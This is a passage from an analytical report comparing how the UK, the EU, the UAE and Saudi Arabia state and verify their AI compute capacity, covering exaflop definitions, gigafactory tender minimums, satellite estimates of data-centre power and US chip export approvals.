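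The target of 420 exaflops is equivalent to about 105 exaflops at dense FP16. A foreign analyst who assumed the British figure was already at dense FP16 would overestimate the planned machines' performance fourfold.

It is less clear whether the 21 includes Dawn. The roadmap's evidence annex, DSIT (2025), bases the twentyfold target on both machines. But Isambard-AI reaches 21 alone, and Computer Weekly attributes the figure to its second phase, whose 5,280 chips provide 20.9 exaflops. An independent website, *UK public-sector AI compute*, counts Dawn as one more exaflop, for a total of 22. Twenty times 22 would be 440, so officials either left Dawn out or lost it in rounding. The difference is 5 per cent, far less than the error from using the wrong rating.

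A bigger uncertainty is how the government will count newer chips. Nvidia's B200 performs about 10,000 teraflops at sparse FP8, so 42,000 of them would meet the 420-exaflop target. The chip is twice as fast with 4-bit numbers, which the annex describes as a common choice for running models. If officials accepted 4-bit ratings as AI exaflops, 21,000 B200s would be enough.

### Progress since the roadmap

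Meeting the target requires about 400 more exaflops. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) puts the cost of the first stage at £250 million, or about £11 million per exaflop. In the roadmap, the government promises "over £1 billion" for the expansion, or about £2.5 million per exaflop. It therefore has to buy computing power at less than a quarter of the earlier price.

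That is more realistic than it sounds. According to the annex, chip performance improves by 31 per cent a year, which compounds to a factor of 3.9 over five years. If chip prices held steady, buying near the end of the decade would bring the government most of the way there. Buying that late would also leave little time to recover from a delayed delivery.

The next addition is Zenith, a supercomputer at Cambridge. *Expression of Interest* (2026), a DSIT notice updated in July, confirms that DSIT and UKRI have funded it. The notice also invited institutions to offer a site for a much larger machine.

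That larger machine is a £750 million national AI supercomputer, which ministers announced in June 2026. It will use several kinds of processor, and the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* gives 2030 as the deployment date. On 6 December the government announced the first purchases for it, contracts worth £146.8 million with three British chip companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026)). EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) reports that the first phase should start in early 2028, but that the government has given no delivery dates for the individual companies.

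These contracts are a riskier way to reach the target than ordering Nvidia chips. The government is acting as an early customer to help the companies bring their products to market, so some of the hardware may arrive late or run slower than planned.

A second £750 million machine, a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, is easy to confuse with this one. It is mainly for scientific simulation, and the roadmap budgets for it separately from the AIRR. Its history shows that British compute promises are not always kept. In 2023 the Conservative government announced an exascale machine for Edinburgh, one that would reach an exaflops at 64-bit precision. Labour cancelled it in August 2024, a month after taking office, and said the previous government had never set aside the money. Salmon describes long arguments between the two parties over whether the funding existed.

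Labour revived the project in 2025, and the roadmap scheduled the machine for early 2027. Builders finished the frame of its building in September 2026, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). EPCC, the Edinburgh centre that will run the machine, reported in its autumn newsletter (EPCC, 2026) that it was still choosing a supplier and expected to open the service in the first quarter of 2028. The project has therefore been cancelled once and delayed by about a year, despite having a named site and a published budget. The 420 exaflops depend partly on another machine, which still had no site in July 2026.

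The government delivered its first two machines quickly. In an evaluation for the government that Salmon reports, the consultancy London Economics calls the speed of the set-up "remarkable" for public infrastructure. It also finds that capacity met demand during the period it studied, though demand was nearing the limit as new groups of users arrived. The evaluation covers only the set-up and first period of operation, so it can't show whether the expansion is on schedule.

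### The 6 GW forecast

The roadmap's other prominent number is 6 gigawatts of "AI-capable" data-centre capacity by 2030, most of which would be private. RCR Wireless' *UK sets 6 GW target for AI-capable DC capacity by 2030* presents the number as a goal, but the roadmap calls it a forecast of what the country will need. The government's language is inconsistent, though, because the annex describes its programme for large data-centre sites as laying the groundwork for at least 6 GW.

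The forecast probably includes ordinary computing too. The roadmap describes 6 GW as three times today's capacity, and the annex gives the capacity of all British data centres as 1.8 GW, most of it for ordinary servers. In the annex's middle scenario, total demand in 2030 is 6.3 GW. Ordinary computing made up two thirds of demand in 2024, and at the annex's projected growth rate of 6 per cent a year, it would account for about 1.7 GW of the 6.3.

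Supply may fall far short. The annex, which relies on modelling by the consultancy McKinsey, forecasts only 3.3 GW in 2030 without government intervention, even after counting announced projects. The government is responding with AI Growth Zones, where it helps developers obtain land and power. It wants several sites that can each serve at least 500 MW by 2030, including one of more than 1 GW.

The roadmap also cites £44 billion of private investment in AI data centres over the previous year. That figure puts a monetary value on announced capacity and gives little idea of how many chips will be running by a given date. Electricity is one obstacle. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reports in September that the country's flagship private project might not get enough power until the next decade. The start-up behind it plans to expand the site from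 50 MW to 90 MW. Even 50 MW would be ten times the capacity of Isambard-AI's 5 MW facility, so a delay there could affect the country's total compute more than anything that happens to the AIRR before 2030.

The annex also converts gigawatts into exaflops, apparently using a different speed rating per GPU from the one behind the AIRR's 21 exaflops. It equates 6.1 GW of private demand with 12,000 exaflops, and elsewhere assumes that a gigawatt can run about a million high-end GPUs. Together these figures imply 1,967 teraflops per GPU, almost exactly the H100's dense FP8 speed. If the annex did use that rating, each exaflops in the demand forecast represents twice as much hardware as an exaflops in the AIRR target.

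This would undermine one of the annex's main comparisons. The annex forecasts that the public sector could need an extra 420 exaflops by 2030, and treats the expanded AIRR as nearly enough to meet that need. If the demand is stated at the dense rating and the AIRR's capacity at the sparse one, the expansion would meet only half the demand. The 12,000 exaflops figure also overstates AI compute, because the 6.1 GW of private demand and 0.2 GW of public demand add up to the 6.3 GW total, which includes ordinary servers.

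### How much of the country's compute the AIRR covers

The roadmap acknowledges that public machines will make up "only a small share" of the UK's compute. Its annex puts data-centre capacity for AI at about 0.5 GW in 2025, while Isambard-AI and Dawn together use less than 0.01 GW. By this rough estimate, the published 21 exaflops cover less than 2 per cent of the country's AI capacity, measured by power.

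Another study for the government gives a much larger share. According to Salmon, the consultancy Technopolis estimates that national programmes meet around 15 per cent of British demand for advanced compute, which it puts at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year. The AIRR's two machines could supply fewer than 60 million GPU-hours a year even if they ran constantly, which is under 0.2 per cent of the lower demand figure. Other national facilities could not plausibly make up the difference between that and 15 per cent.

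The 15 per cent comes from a survey that Technopolis warns probably over-represents people who already use national facilities. It is a better indication of where those researchers get their computing time than of a share of the nation's chips. The estimate of total demand is also a doubtful guide to the number of machines in Britain. Thirty-three billion hours would keep 3.8 million H100s running all year, which would need about 5 GW of IT power, nearly three times the combined capacity of all the country's data centres.

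### Why outsiders can check these machines

The British disclosure covers only a small part of the national stock, but for that part it is the easiest to verify of those examined so far. The government names each machine, its operator, its location, and the model and number of its chips. Anyone can multiply the chip count by the manufacturer's rating, and doing so revealed the missing definition of an AI exaflop. China's quarterly total does not include these details, and India's table of suppliers shows only commitments.

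Outside evidence also confirms that the machines work. Salmon notes that Isambard-AI ranked 15th in the world and Dawn 117th in the November 2026 Top500. The ranking tests a whole machine at once, so an operator could not achieve the same result with thousands of chips uninstalled. The 64-bit test doesn't measure the 21 exaflops directly, but it shows whether the hardware behind that figure exists. The machines ranked 11th and 92nd a year earlier, but their fall doesn't mean they became slower, because other owners keep adding faster machines.

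Users provide a further check on the machine's declared size. Researchers at 43 British universities had run 414 projects by the time of the London Economics evaluation. A government that exaggerated the size of such a machine would have to mislead its operators and many of its users. A secret military cluster has no comparable group of outside users.

Later additions to the AIRR may be harder to check. DSIT plans to combine supercomputers with rented cloud capacity, which could be spread over several commercial data centres and change from month to month. The three British companies' chips will also lack the long public record that Nvidia's have, so foreign analysts may have to rely on the makers' own ratings. The government would need to publish which chips each addition uses, and the precision at which it counts their performance, to keep the figure as easy to verify at 420 exaflops as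 it was at 21.

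## The EU's AI factories and gigafactories

The EU states its plans in numbers of chips and supports two tiers of sites. AI factories are centres built around public supercomputers, the most powerful of which has about 24,000 H100e. AI gigafactories are supposed to have at least three times that, but in early December 2026 the EU was still collecting bids to build them. Every gigafactory figure is therefore a target, although the tender documents specify unusually precisely what a winning bidder must install.

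### A legal definition without a number

EuroHPC JU, an EU body that buys supercomputers together with European governments, runs both programmes. Its slides for prospective bidders, *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), report 19 AI factories in 16 countries and an investment of €2.6 billion.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which amended EuroHPC's founding law, defines a gigafactory as a large, up-to-date site with "sufficient capacity to handle the complete lifecycle" of "very large AI models and applications", from development to large-scale use. It must combine "AI-optimised computing capacity" with a supporting data centre, secure access for cloud users and specialised support services, and its energy and water supply must be environmentally sustainable.

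This definition doesn't specify a number of chips. The figure of 100,000 comes from other documents, such as the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), a briefing note for a ministerial debate. The note gives "beyond 100,000 advanced AI chips" as an example, compared with 25,000 in the largest AI factory. The regulation itself gives only a multiple, in a recital, which explains the law's purpose but isn't binding. According to the recital, the next generation of leading models will probably need sites with at least three to four times as many of the most advanced AI processors as the most powerful AI factories have.

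The regulation doesn't define "advanced AI processors" either, though it uses the phrase in a clause that lets EuroHPC negotiate supply contracts for chips. A site with 100,000 processors would have 100,000 H100e if they were H100s, about 250,000 if they were B200s and 880,000 if they were Rubins rated at FP8.

The gigafactory tender mostly closes this gap. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set the minimum at 75,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) for a medium-sized site and 100,000 for a large one. They treat the German supercomputer JUPITER, with about 24,000 H100e, as the most powerful AI factory. The minimums are slightly above three and four times JUPITER's figure (72,000 and 96,000), so EuroHPC seems to have rounded up the recital's multiples.

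A bidder could therefore build a medium-sized gigafactory with about 30,000 B200s. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025) had already defined a gigafactory as at least 100,000 H100 equivalents. But anyone who took the earlier documents to mean 100,000 of the newest chips would have overestimated the planned computing power severalfold.

The number of chips needed to reach the 75,000 minimum depends on their performance scores. According to the slides, EuroHPC bases the score for each type of chip on manufacturers' data, and bidders who choose an unlisted chip must propose and justify a score. About 8,500 Rubins would reach the minimum if the scores follow FP8 speeds, and about 19,000 if they follow FP16 speeds.

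### From announcement to tender

The gigafactory plan began with InvestAI, a funding initiative that the Commission announced in February 2025. Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories* describes it as mobilising €20 billion, and Digital Watch's *EU advances ambitious gigafactory programme for AI leadership* reports that up to five sites are expected.

In April 2025 the Commission and EuroHPC invited expressions of interest in building AI gigafactories. By June they had received 76, covering 60 sites in 16 member states, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations*. The respondents expected to buy at least three million of the latest GPUs in total, according to a Commission statement quoted by BeBeez. If those were all B200s, they would amount to 7.5 million H100e, more than a third of the world's total at the end of 2025. None of the respondents had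 committed to anything, so the three million figure is weak evidence even of future capacity.

The European Parliament, which could only give an opinion on the regulation, voted in December 2025, and its adopted text (European Parliament, 2025) kept the multiple of three to four. The Council adopted the regulation on 16 January 2026. The tender was already late by then, because the Commission had first planned it for the end of 2025. EuroHPC JU later told prospective bidders to expect it in February 2026 or afterwards, and published it on 30 July.

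In its July announcement, the EU promised up to seven sites, up to €10 billion of EU and national money and at least €20 billion of private investment, as summarised in ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). Bids were due on 12 November, with decisions expected by early 2027.

EuroHPC has since moved the deadline repeatedly:

- In October it allowed bidders until 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that it had received no bids.
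- On 5 November it gave bidders for the medium-sized sites until 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)).
- In late November it gave bidders for the large sites until 30 December, to allow them more time to prepare, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

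The absence of bids in October proves little, since the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies often submit large bids at the last moment. The budget delays are a more serious sign, because the EU pays only if governments at least match its contribution. In Sedlák's *Sliby vs. realita*, a manager at České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company that plans to bid, said another unexpected postponement looked unprofessional.

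The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027, although it may have only weeks to evaluate the bids for medium-sized sites. The requirements may also have changed. In November, Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels was demanding more powerful chips, which would push bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive models.

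### What the tender reveals

The July announcement gives readers the number of sites and the money, but no chip count. The tender specifications are far more informative:

| | Medium site | Large site | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Phase 1 minimum (H100e) | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Phase 2 minimum (H100e) | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
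| EU money, phase 2, at most | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| Phase 2 minimum power | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |

A medium-sized gigafactory can open with 25,000 H100 equivalents, almost exactly the size of JUPITER. It reaches gigafactory scale only in the second phase, and the EU does not yet have the €4 billion it would contribute to that phase. That money depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, and governments would have to match it. About €8 billion of the announced €10 billion is therefore provisional.

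The minimums could also make the programme look smaller than it will be. Bidders may install any number of chips above the minimum, though the EU's contribution stays the same, and the power requirement leaves room for many more. At the half a kilowatt per H100e that Epoch AI projects for Abu Dhabi in 2028, 930 MW could support almost 1.9 million H100e, three times the minimum. The number may be nearer 1.3 million, because the tender's definition of "IT load" seems to include cooling and other supporting equipment. Estimates based on the programme's megawatts will therefore be much higher than those based on the chip minimums.

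A consortium can also combine locations in one or more countries into a single "large" site, provided that one of them reaches 75,000 H100e. The regulation requires very fast connections between the locations, but 75,000 H100e in one place would still be more useful to a model developer for training than the same amount scattered across Europe.

### Who pays, owns and uses the chips

The EU pays up to 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, excluding the building, and one or more governments must at least match it, so the public share is about a third. The consortium pays for everything else, including operation. EuroHPC estimates the total investment at €4–5 billion or more per site; the Council's November 2025 note had put it at €3–5 billion.

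The regulation lets EuroHPC either help buy the equipment and own a corresponding share for at least five years, or commit in advance to buying computing time of the same value. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the tender uses the second method, so the EU would be a customer and the consortium would own the chips. Public users would receive computing time in proportion to the public contribution, up to about a third of the total. A foreign analyst who listed all 600,000 H100e as the EU's computing power would be counting mostly private, commercial capacity.

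A gigafactory must be in a member state, and EU citizens or companies must control the consortium's lead partner. Other consortium members can come from outside the EU, and Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and India among the eligible countries. The rules exclude companies by country and security risk, not by name. EuroHPC's slides apply the restrictions by country to subcontractors too, and CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, a copy of the Commission's text, refers to hardware from Europe or "likeminded countries". Huawei's chips are therefore probably excluded, although the documents don't mention the company.

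An exception for big customers lets global cloud companies rent part of a gigafactory and run their own services there without meeting the EU's general sovereignty conditions. They must still accept screening of their users, and a public board must approve any access agreement with a foreign organisation that could affect the EU's security. An American company might control the day-to-day use of a large share of the chips, even though they would be on EU territory.

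For other states, the payment schedule may be the most useful part of the tender. Public payments begin only after a site has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate, and EuroHPC must audit the second phase as well. If EuroHPC announced that payments had started, that would be good evidence that at least 25,000 or 40,000 H100e were installed. India's commitments and China's quarterly total have no comparable public test.

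That evidence is still some way off. A consortium has up to 18 months after signing its contract to open the first phase, so one that signed in spring 2027 could open as late as autumn 2028. It then has up to 12 months for the second phase, counted from when the money becomes available. None of the 600,000 H100e counts as a holding until chips are running.

The EU's present holding is much smaller and harder to add up. JUPITER alone has about 11 per cent of the capacity that the seven sites must have in phase 1, and 4 per cent of the final minimum. The number of AI factories is little help in estimating the rest, because the other 18 are all less powerful than JUPITER, and the January regulation still describes the most advanced factories as sites that "will be equipped" with state-of-the-art chips. Multiplying 19 factories by 25,000 chips would give 475,000, almost certainly a large overestimate.

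### Demand and imported chips

Critics doubt that Europe has enough customers for these sites. The think tank interface argues that gigafactories can meet their goal of training and running leading models only if planners account for demand from the start. It describes them as GPU clusters, which usually earn money either from one large customer, often a leading AI developer, or from many small ones. The EU's plan is closer to the single-customer model, and Europe has few developers that could use 75,000 H100e.

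Open Future expects some of the missing demand to come from the American cloud companies whose dominance the programme is meant to reduce. It also objects to the assumption that European AI will need very large central sites. By building them ahead of demand, the EU would steer developers towards AI that needs them.

The gigafactories will also depend on American chips, as Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, which makes a shortage less likely but leaves the EU reliant on US companies and export policy.

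The Commission argues that Europe can't wait. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, calls access to computing power on this scale a "strategic necessity", according to W.Media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*. The tender also addresses some of the criticism. Bidders must show evidence of customers and a plan to win more European ones. They are expected to have a European-controlled software system working within four years of opening, and EuroHPC encourages them to add European chips in phase 2.

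These conditions address software better than chips, because using European hardware is optional. They also don't guarantee demand, so a consortium that lacks customers could stop at the phase 1 minimum or leave many of its chips idle, as some Chinese data centres have.

### Estimating compute from energy reports

Gigafactories are only part of Europe's computing power. The EU has not published a total for the rest, but it collects data that could help estimate one. Under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power report annually to a European database, including each site's installed IT power, floor area, and electricity and water use. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

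The 500 kW threshold is low enough to cover most serious AI sites. That is enough power for about 360 H100s, and a tenth of the 5 MW that one proposal for verifying AI agreements considered. However, the Commission publishes only totals and averages for each country and for the EU, and keeps the reports on individual sites confidential. The directive behind the regulation also requires operators to publish some information themselves, but exempts trade secrets.

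As in India, national power totals give only a loose upper limit on AI compute, because they include ordinary servers. Changes from year to year may be more informative. A gigafactory that added 120 MW would stand out in a small country with few data centres, but it could go unnoticed in Germany's total. The growth would confirm that somebody had installed equipment, but not which chips they had used.

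The Commission itself could do much better with the site reports. AI chips draw far more power per square metre than ordinary servers, so officials could divide installed power by floor area to find likely AI sites, then ask the operators which chips they use. The calculation would need no new reporting system, but the EU would have to change its confidentiality rules before another government could repeat it.

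## Gulf announcements and what satellites and export licences show

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia announce their AI plans in gigawatts of electrical power. The best-known project is a 5 GW campus planned for Abu Dhabi. At the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for early 2028, it would hold about 10 million H100e, half the world's total at the end of 2025. Far less computing capacity has arrived. Both countries need US permission to buy advanced American chips, and in November 2025 the United States approved enough for about 70 MW in each. In early December 2026 there was still no public sign that the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus had opened, while Saudi Arabia was running a few clusters of undisclosed size.

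### One project with three sizes

The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the 5 GW "UAE-US AI Campus" in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) names G42, an Emirati AI company, as the builder and puts the first phase at 1 GW. This phase is Stargate UAE, the first foreign site of Stargate, the data-centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. A week later, OpenAI promised in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that the first 200 MW of the cluster would go live in 2026.

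The 200 MW are part of the 1 GW, which is part of the 5 GW, so adding the three figures counts the first 200 MW three times. Only those 200 MW have had a firm date. G42 told Varghese (*New update on Stargate UAE*) that it had no confirmed timeline for the rest of the cluster or the campus. The four gigawatts outside the cluster also lacked confirmed customers. In October 2025 a G42 official told Reuters reporter Maccioni that the company was discussing them with other American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies). Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) names Google and Microsoft among the companies in talks.

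The UAE may never build the single campus as originally planned. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the Emirati government will probably spread the 5 GW over several sites and is considering putting some of them underground or inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Reuters' sources expected the first phase to go ahead at the original site with extra protection.

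Published costs for the 1 GW cluster also vary. Reuters gives $30 billion and Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion, but IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a newswire text, gives "up to $10 billion". Epoch AI puts the first 200 MW at $7.6 billion, so the $10 billion figure would be more plausible for that first block than for the whole cluster.

### Has the first block opened?

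The promised date became more precise and then vaguer. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, said the 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). By June 2026 the date was "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In late October, after the third quarter had ended, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that G42 still expected to open the block in 2026 but gave no date.

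Epoch AI's entry for the site, updated on 18 November, lists current computing power as zero. The first block therefore seems to have missed its third-quarter target. It could still open before the end of the year, or some of its chips could already be running without an announcement.

Nobody has published the number of chips on site either. Al Mubarak said in December 2025 that the UAE had a "couple of thousand" chips. He was probably counting only recent, advanced ones, since foreign cloud companies already had data centres in the country. In *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*, Mujtaba quotes an Emirati embassy statement from about May 2026 that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived and more were on the way, but gives no number.

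A full block would need about 100,000 GB300s, which are Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs packaged with ordinary processors. IT Business Net uses an estimate of 140 kilowatts for a system of 72 GPUs. At that rate, the roughly 1,400 systems needed would draw about 196 megawatts, very close to the planned power.

### Saudi Arabia's targets and deliveries

Saudi Arabia's main AI company is HUMAIN, which belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. It has announced a series of overlapping plans:

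| Announced or reported | Plan | Due |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | up to 500 MW with several hundred thousand Nvidia GPUs, starting with 18,000 GB300s | about 2030 |
| November 2025 | up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs in Saudi Arabia and the United States | about 2028 |
| September 2026 | up to 250 MW with AMD and Cisco, as part of up to 1 GW | from 2027, with 1 GW by 2030 |
| September 2026 | up to 1.9 GW in total, then up to 6.6 GW | 2030 and 2034 |
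| October 2026 | up to 84 MW with about 27,000 Nvidia GPUs | mostly mid-2027 |

NVIDIA published the first plan and HUMAIN (2025) the second, which includes chips in the United States. No two of these rows can safely be added together. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) notes that HUMAIN has not said whether the latest 84 MW count towards its earlier targets.

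Middle East AI News reported in September 2026 that HUMAIN's cloud service was using Nvidia B300s, which are also Blackwell Ultra GPUs, and that customers already occupied more than 90 per cent of the cluster. The Saudi commerce ministry, one of the first customers, uses it for inspections and fraud detection. AMD chips were also serving customers, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Neither report gives the number of chips installed.

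The October plan allows a rough upper limit for the Nvidia cluster. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported, as EconoTimes relays, that the 84 MW consist of:

- 14 MW of B300s, or about 6,000 GPUs
- 20 MW of the newer Rubin GPUs for HUMAIN's own cloud, due in July or August 2027
- 50 MW of Rubins for an unnamed American customer, due in June 2027

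HUMAIN had already said in September that its cloud would reach about 35 MW by mid-2027. The first two items in the October announcement add up to 34 MW, so it probably describes much the same expansion. If Rubins will use 20 of the 35 MW, the B300s can use at most about 15 MW, which is roughly 6,000 GPUs, or 15,000 H100e. HUMAIN may have been running only part of them in September. A cluster of this size is easier to keep in heavy use than the hundreds of thousands of GPUs in the earlier plans.

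Construction of the larger sites has barely begun. HUMAIN and its partner DataVolt started work on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea coast around the beginning of September (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). Later that month, HUMAIN appointed an infrastructure contractor for a 6 GW campus under a contract that involves the builder from an early stage (MEED, *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure*, 2026). In October, it was still seeking bids to build a 100 MW data centre in Riyadh (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026).

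HUMAIN's recent loans give a clearer idea of its near-term plans. In November 2026 a Saudi state fund agreed to lend it up to $293 million for GPUs drawing about 25 MW, and up to $373 million for power lines and substations that could eventually serve 1 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). A headline about a newly financed gigawatt would therefore describe the grid connections, which could eventually carry forty times the power drawn by the GPUs in the same deal. The loan may not cover even the 25 MW of GPUs, since Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost $26 million per megawatt, or $650 million for 25 MW, more than twice the amount lent for them.

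### How satellites measure a data centre

Satellite images can test whether an announced data centre exists and roughly how much power it could use. Epoch AI makes its estimates in five steps:

1. Its researchers find the site through company announcements, news or satellite images. They recognise a large AI data centre by its cooling units, its rows of backup generators and the electrical substation beside it.
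2. They date the construction. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. For finer detail they buy images from companies such as Vantor and Airbus.
3. They count the cooling units, and the fans on each, and estimate every unit's capacity with a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so cooling capacity indicates how much power the computing equipment can draw.
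4. They infer the type of chip from what the owner had probably bought by then, assuming that chips start work about three months after their sale, and then convert the site's power into a number of chips.
5. They compare the result with building permits, pollution permits for the generators, and company statements.

The formula for the third step is:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

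The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Suppose a building has 60 cooling units of 2 MW each and an overhead of 1.2. Its IT power is 60 × 2 ÷ 1.2 = 100 MW. If each GB300 needs 2 kW, including its share of the other equipment, the building can support 50,000 of them, or about 125,000 H100e.

Epoch AI says that 80 per cent of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the invented building, the range is 71 to 140 MW. Where another figure was available for comparison, the cooling model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of it, although Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data. In theory, a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or double the estimate, depending on how the owner runs it.

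Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building of that size. Some Amazon data centres hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI publishes its method but not detailed instructions for analysing the images, which makes it harder for others to repeat the work.

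Even a perfect estimate of cooling capacity would leave the number of chips uncertain, because a data centre with a third of its racks filled can have the same equipment on its roof as a full one. Satellite images also don't show who uses the data centre, and Epoch AI often has to infer this from company deals.

### An old image of Abu Dhabi

Epoch AI had little to measure at Stargate UAE. Its entry for the site lists the type of cooling as unknown and includes one high-resolution image, taken on 16 November 2025. Builders had started clearing land in June. By November two buildings were partly finished, and there was no clear evidence that work on others had begun.

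Without data on cooling, the satellite evidence is a better check on the pace of construction than on the site's power. The figures of 200 MW and 1 GW match the companies' own announcements, so they do not independently confirm them. The image does show that construction had started.

Epoch AI predicted the opening date from a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which was more than a year late and due in December 2026. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman project but were progressing faster, so Epoch AI expected the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi to open in the same month. Its central estimate for the full gigawatt, January 2028, depends on eight more 100 MW buildings that it had not yet seen. The image predates the war, and the entry does not account for the protective work that Reuters describes.

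The war made newer images harder to obtain. By March 2026, the two main American satellite companies, Planet and Vantor, were delaying or blocking images of the Middle East (Arana, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, 2026). In April, Planet told customers it would withhold the images indefinitely because the US government had asked all satellite companies to do so (Shakil, 2026). Vantor, one of Epoch AI's suppliers, told Columbia Journalism Review that it had received no explicit request (*Blind Spots*, 2026).

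These restrictions may explain part of the gap, but they don't explain why Epoch AI had no image from December, January or February. Other satellite images also remained available. Journalists covering the war switched to images from the European Copernicus programme, which operates Sentinel-2, and bought sharper ones from Airbus. Sentinel-2 could show whether the roofs were finished and whether builders had started on more land, but not how many fans there were.

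Relying on American satellites is still a weakness. American satellite companies need a licence from the US government, which can legally order them to withhold images for national security. It has never formally used that power, but Planet's decision suggests that a request can be enough. The government can therefore influence how easily others can check on the Abu Dhabi project, which it helped to launch and whose chips it approves.

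### What the export approvals allow

Export licences provide a way to check announcements without seeing the site. A Gulf buyer needs an American export licence for advanced chips. The Commerce Department decides how many the company may buy and on what conditions, and suppliers can't legally ship it more than that number, even if an announcement gives a higher figure.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorises G42 and HUMAIN each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, dates the statement to 19 November 2025. Both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement does not list in detail. The department's export control bureau monitors whether they comply.

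If the department means single GPUs, 35,000 would supply about 88,000 H100e and draw about 70 MW of IT power, enough to fill roughly a third of Stargate UAE's first block, 7 per cent of the cluster or 1.4 per cent of the campus. The wording is slightly ambiguous because one GB300 superchip contains two GPUs, a problem that also affects counts of GB200s. If the department means superchips, the approval would cover 70,000 GPUs, still too few to fill the first block.

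HUMAIN announced its plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs on the day of the approval, which covered about 6 per cent of that number. The company wouldn't need an export licence for chips it installs in the United States, but it hasn't said how many will go there, so the approval can't show how far the Saudi part of the plan exceeds what Washington had allowed.

HUMAIN's more modest plan for 84 MW would exceed the licence's limit whether the chips are compared at dense FP8 or at FP16. A Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as a GB300 at dense FP8 and 1.6 times as fast at FP16, so the 21,000 Rubins and 6,000 B300s would together equal 79,500 GB300s by the first measure and 39,600 by the second. Without the American customer's share, the plan falls to about 27,000 GB300s at FP8, which is within the limit, though the AMD chips may use some of the remaining allowance. HUMAIN would probably need further approval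 for the customer's 50 MW, unless the customer obtains its own.

The 35,000 limit applies to one buyer, not a whole country. Epoch AI cites reports of an arrangement that would let G42, Oracle or both buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year for the UAE. One year's allowance would fill the first 200 MW. The remaining 1.77 million H100e that Epoch AI projects for the cluster would take about 200,000 Rubins. That would be two more years' allowance if Washington counted each Rubin as one chip.

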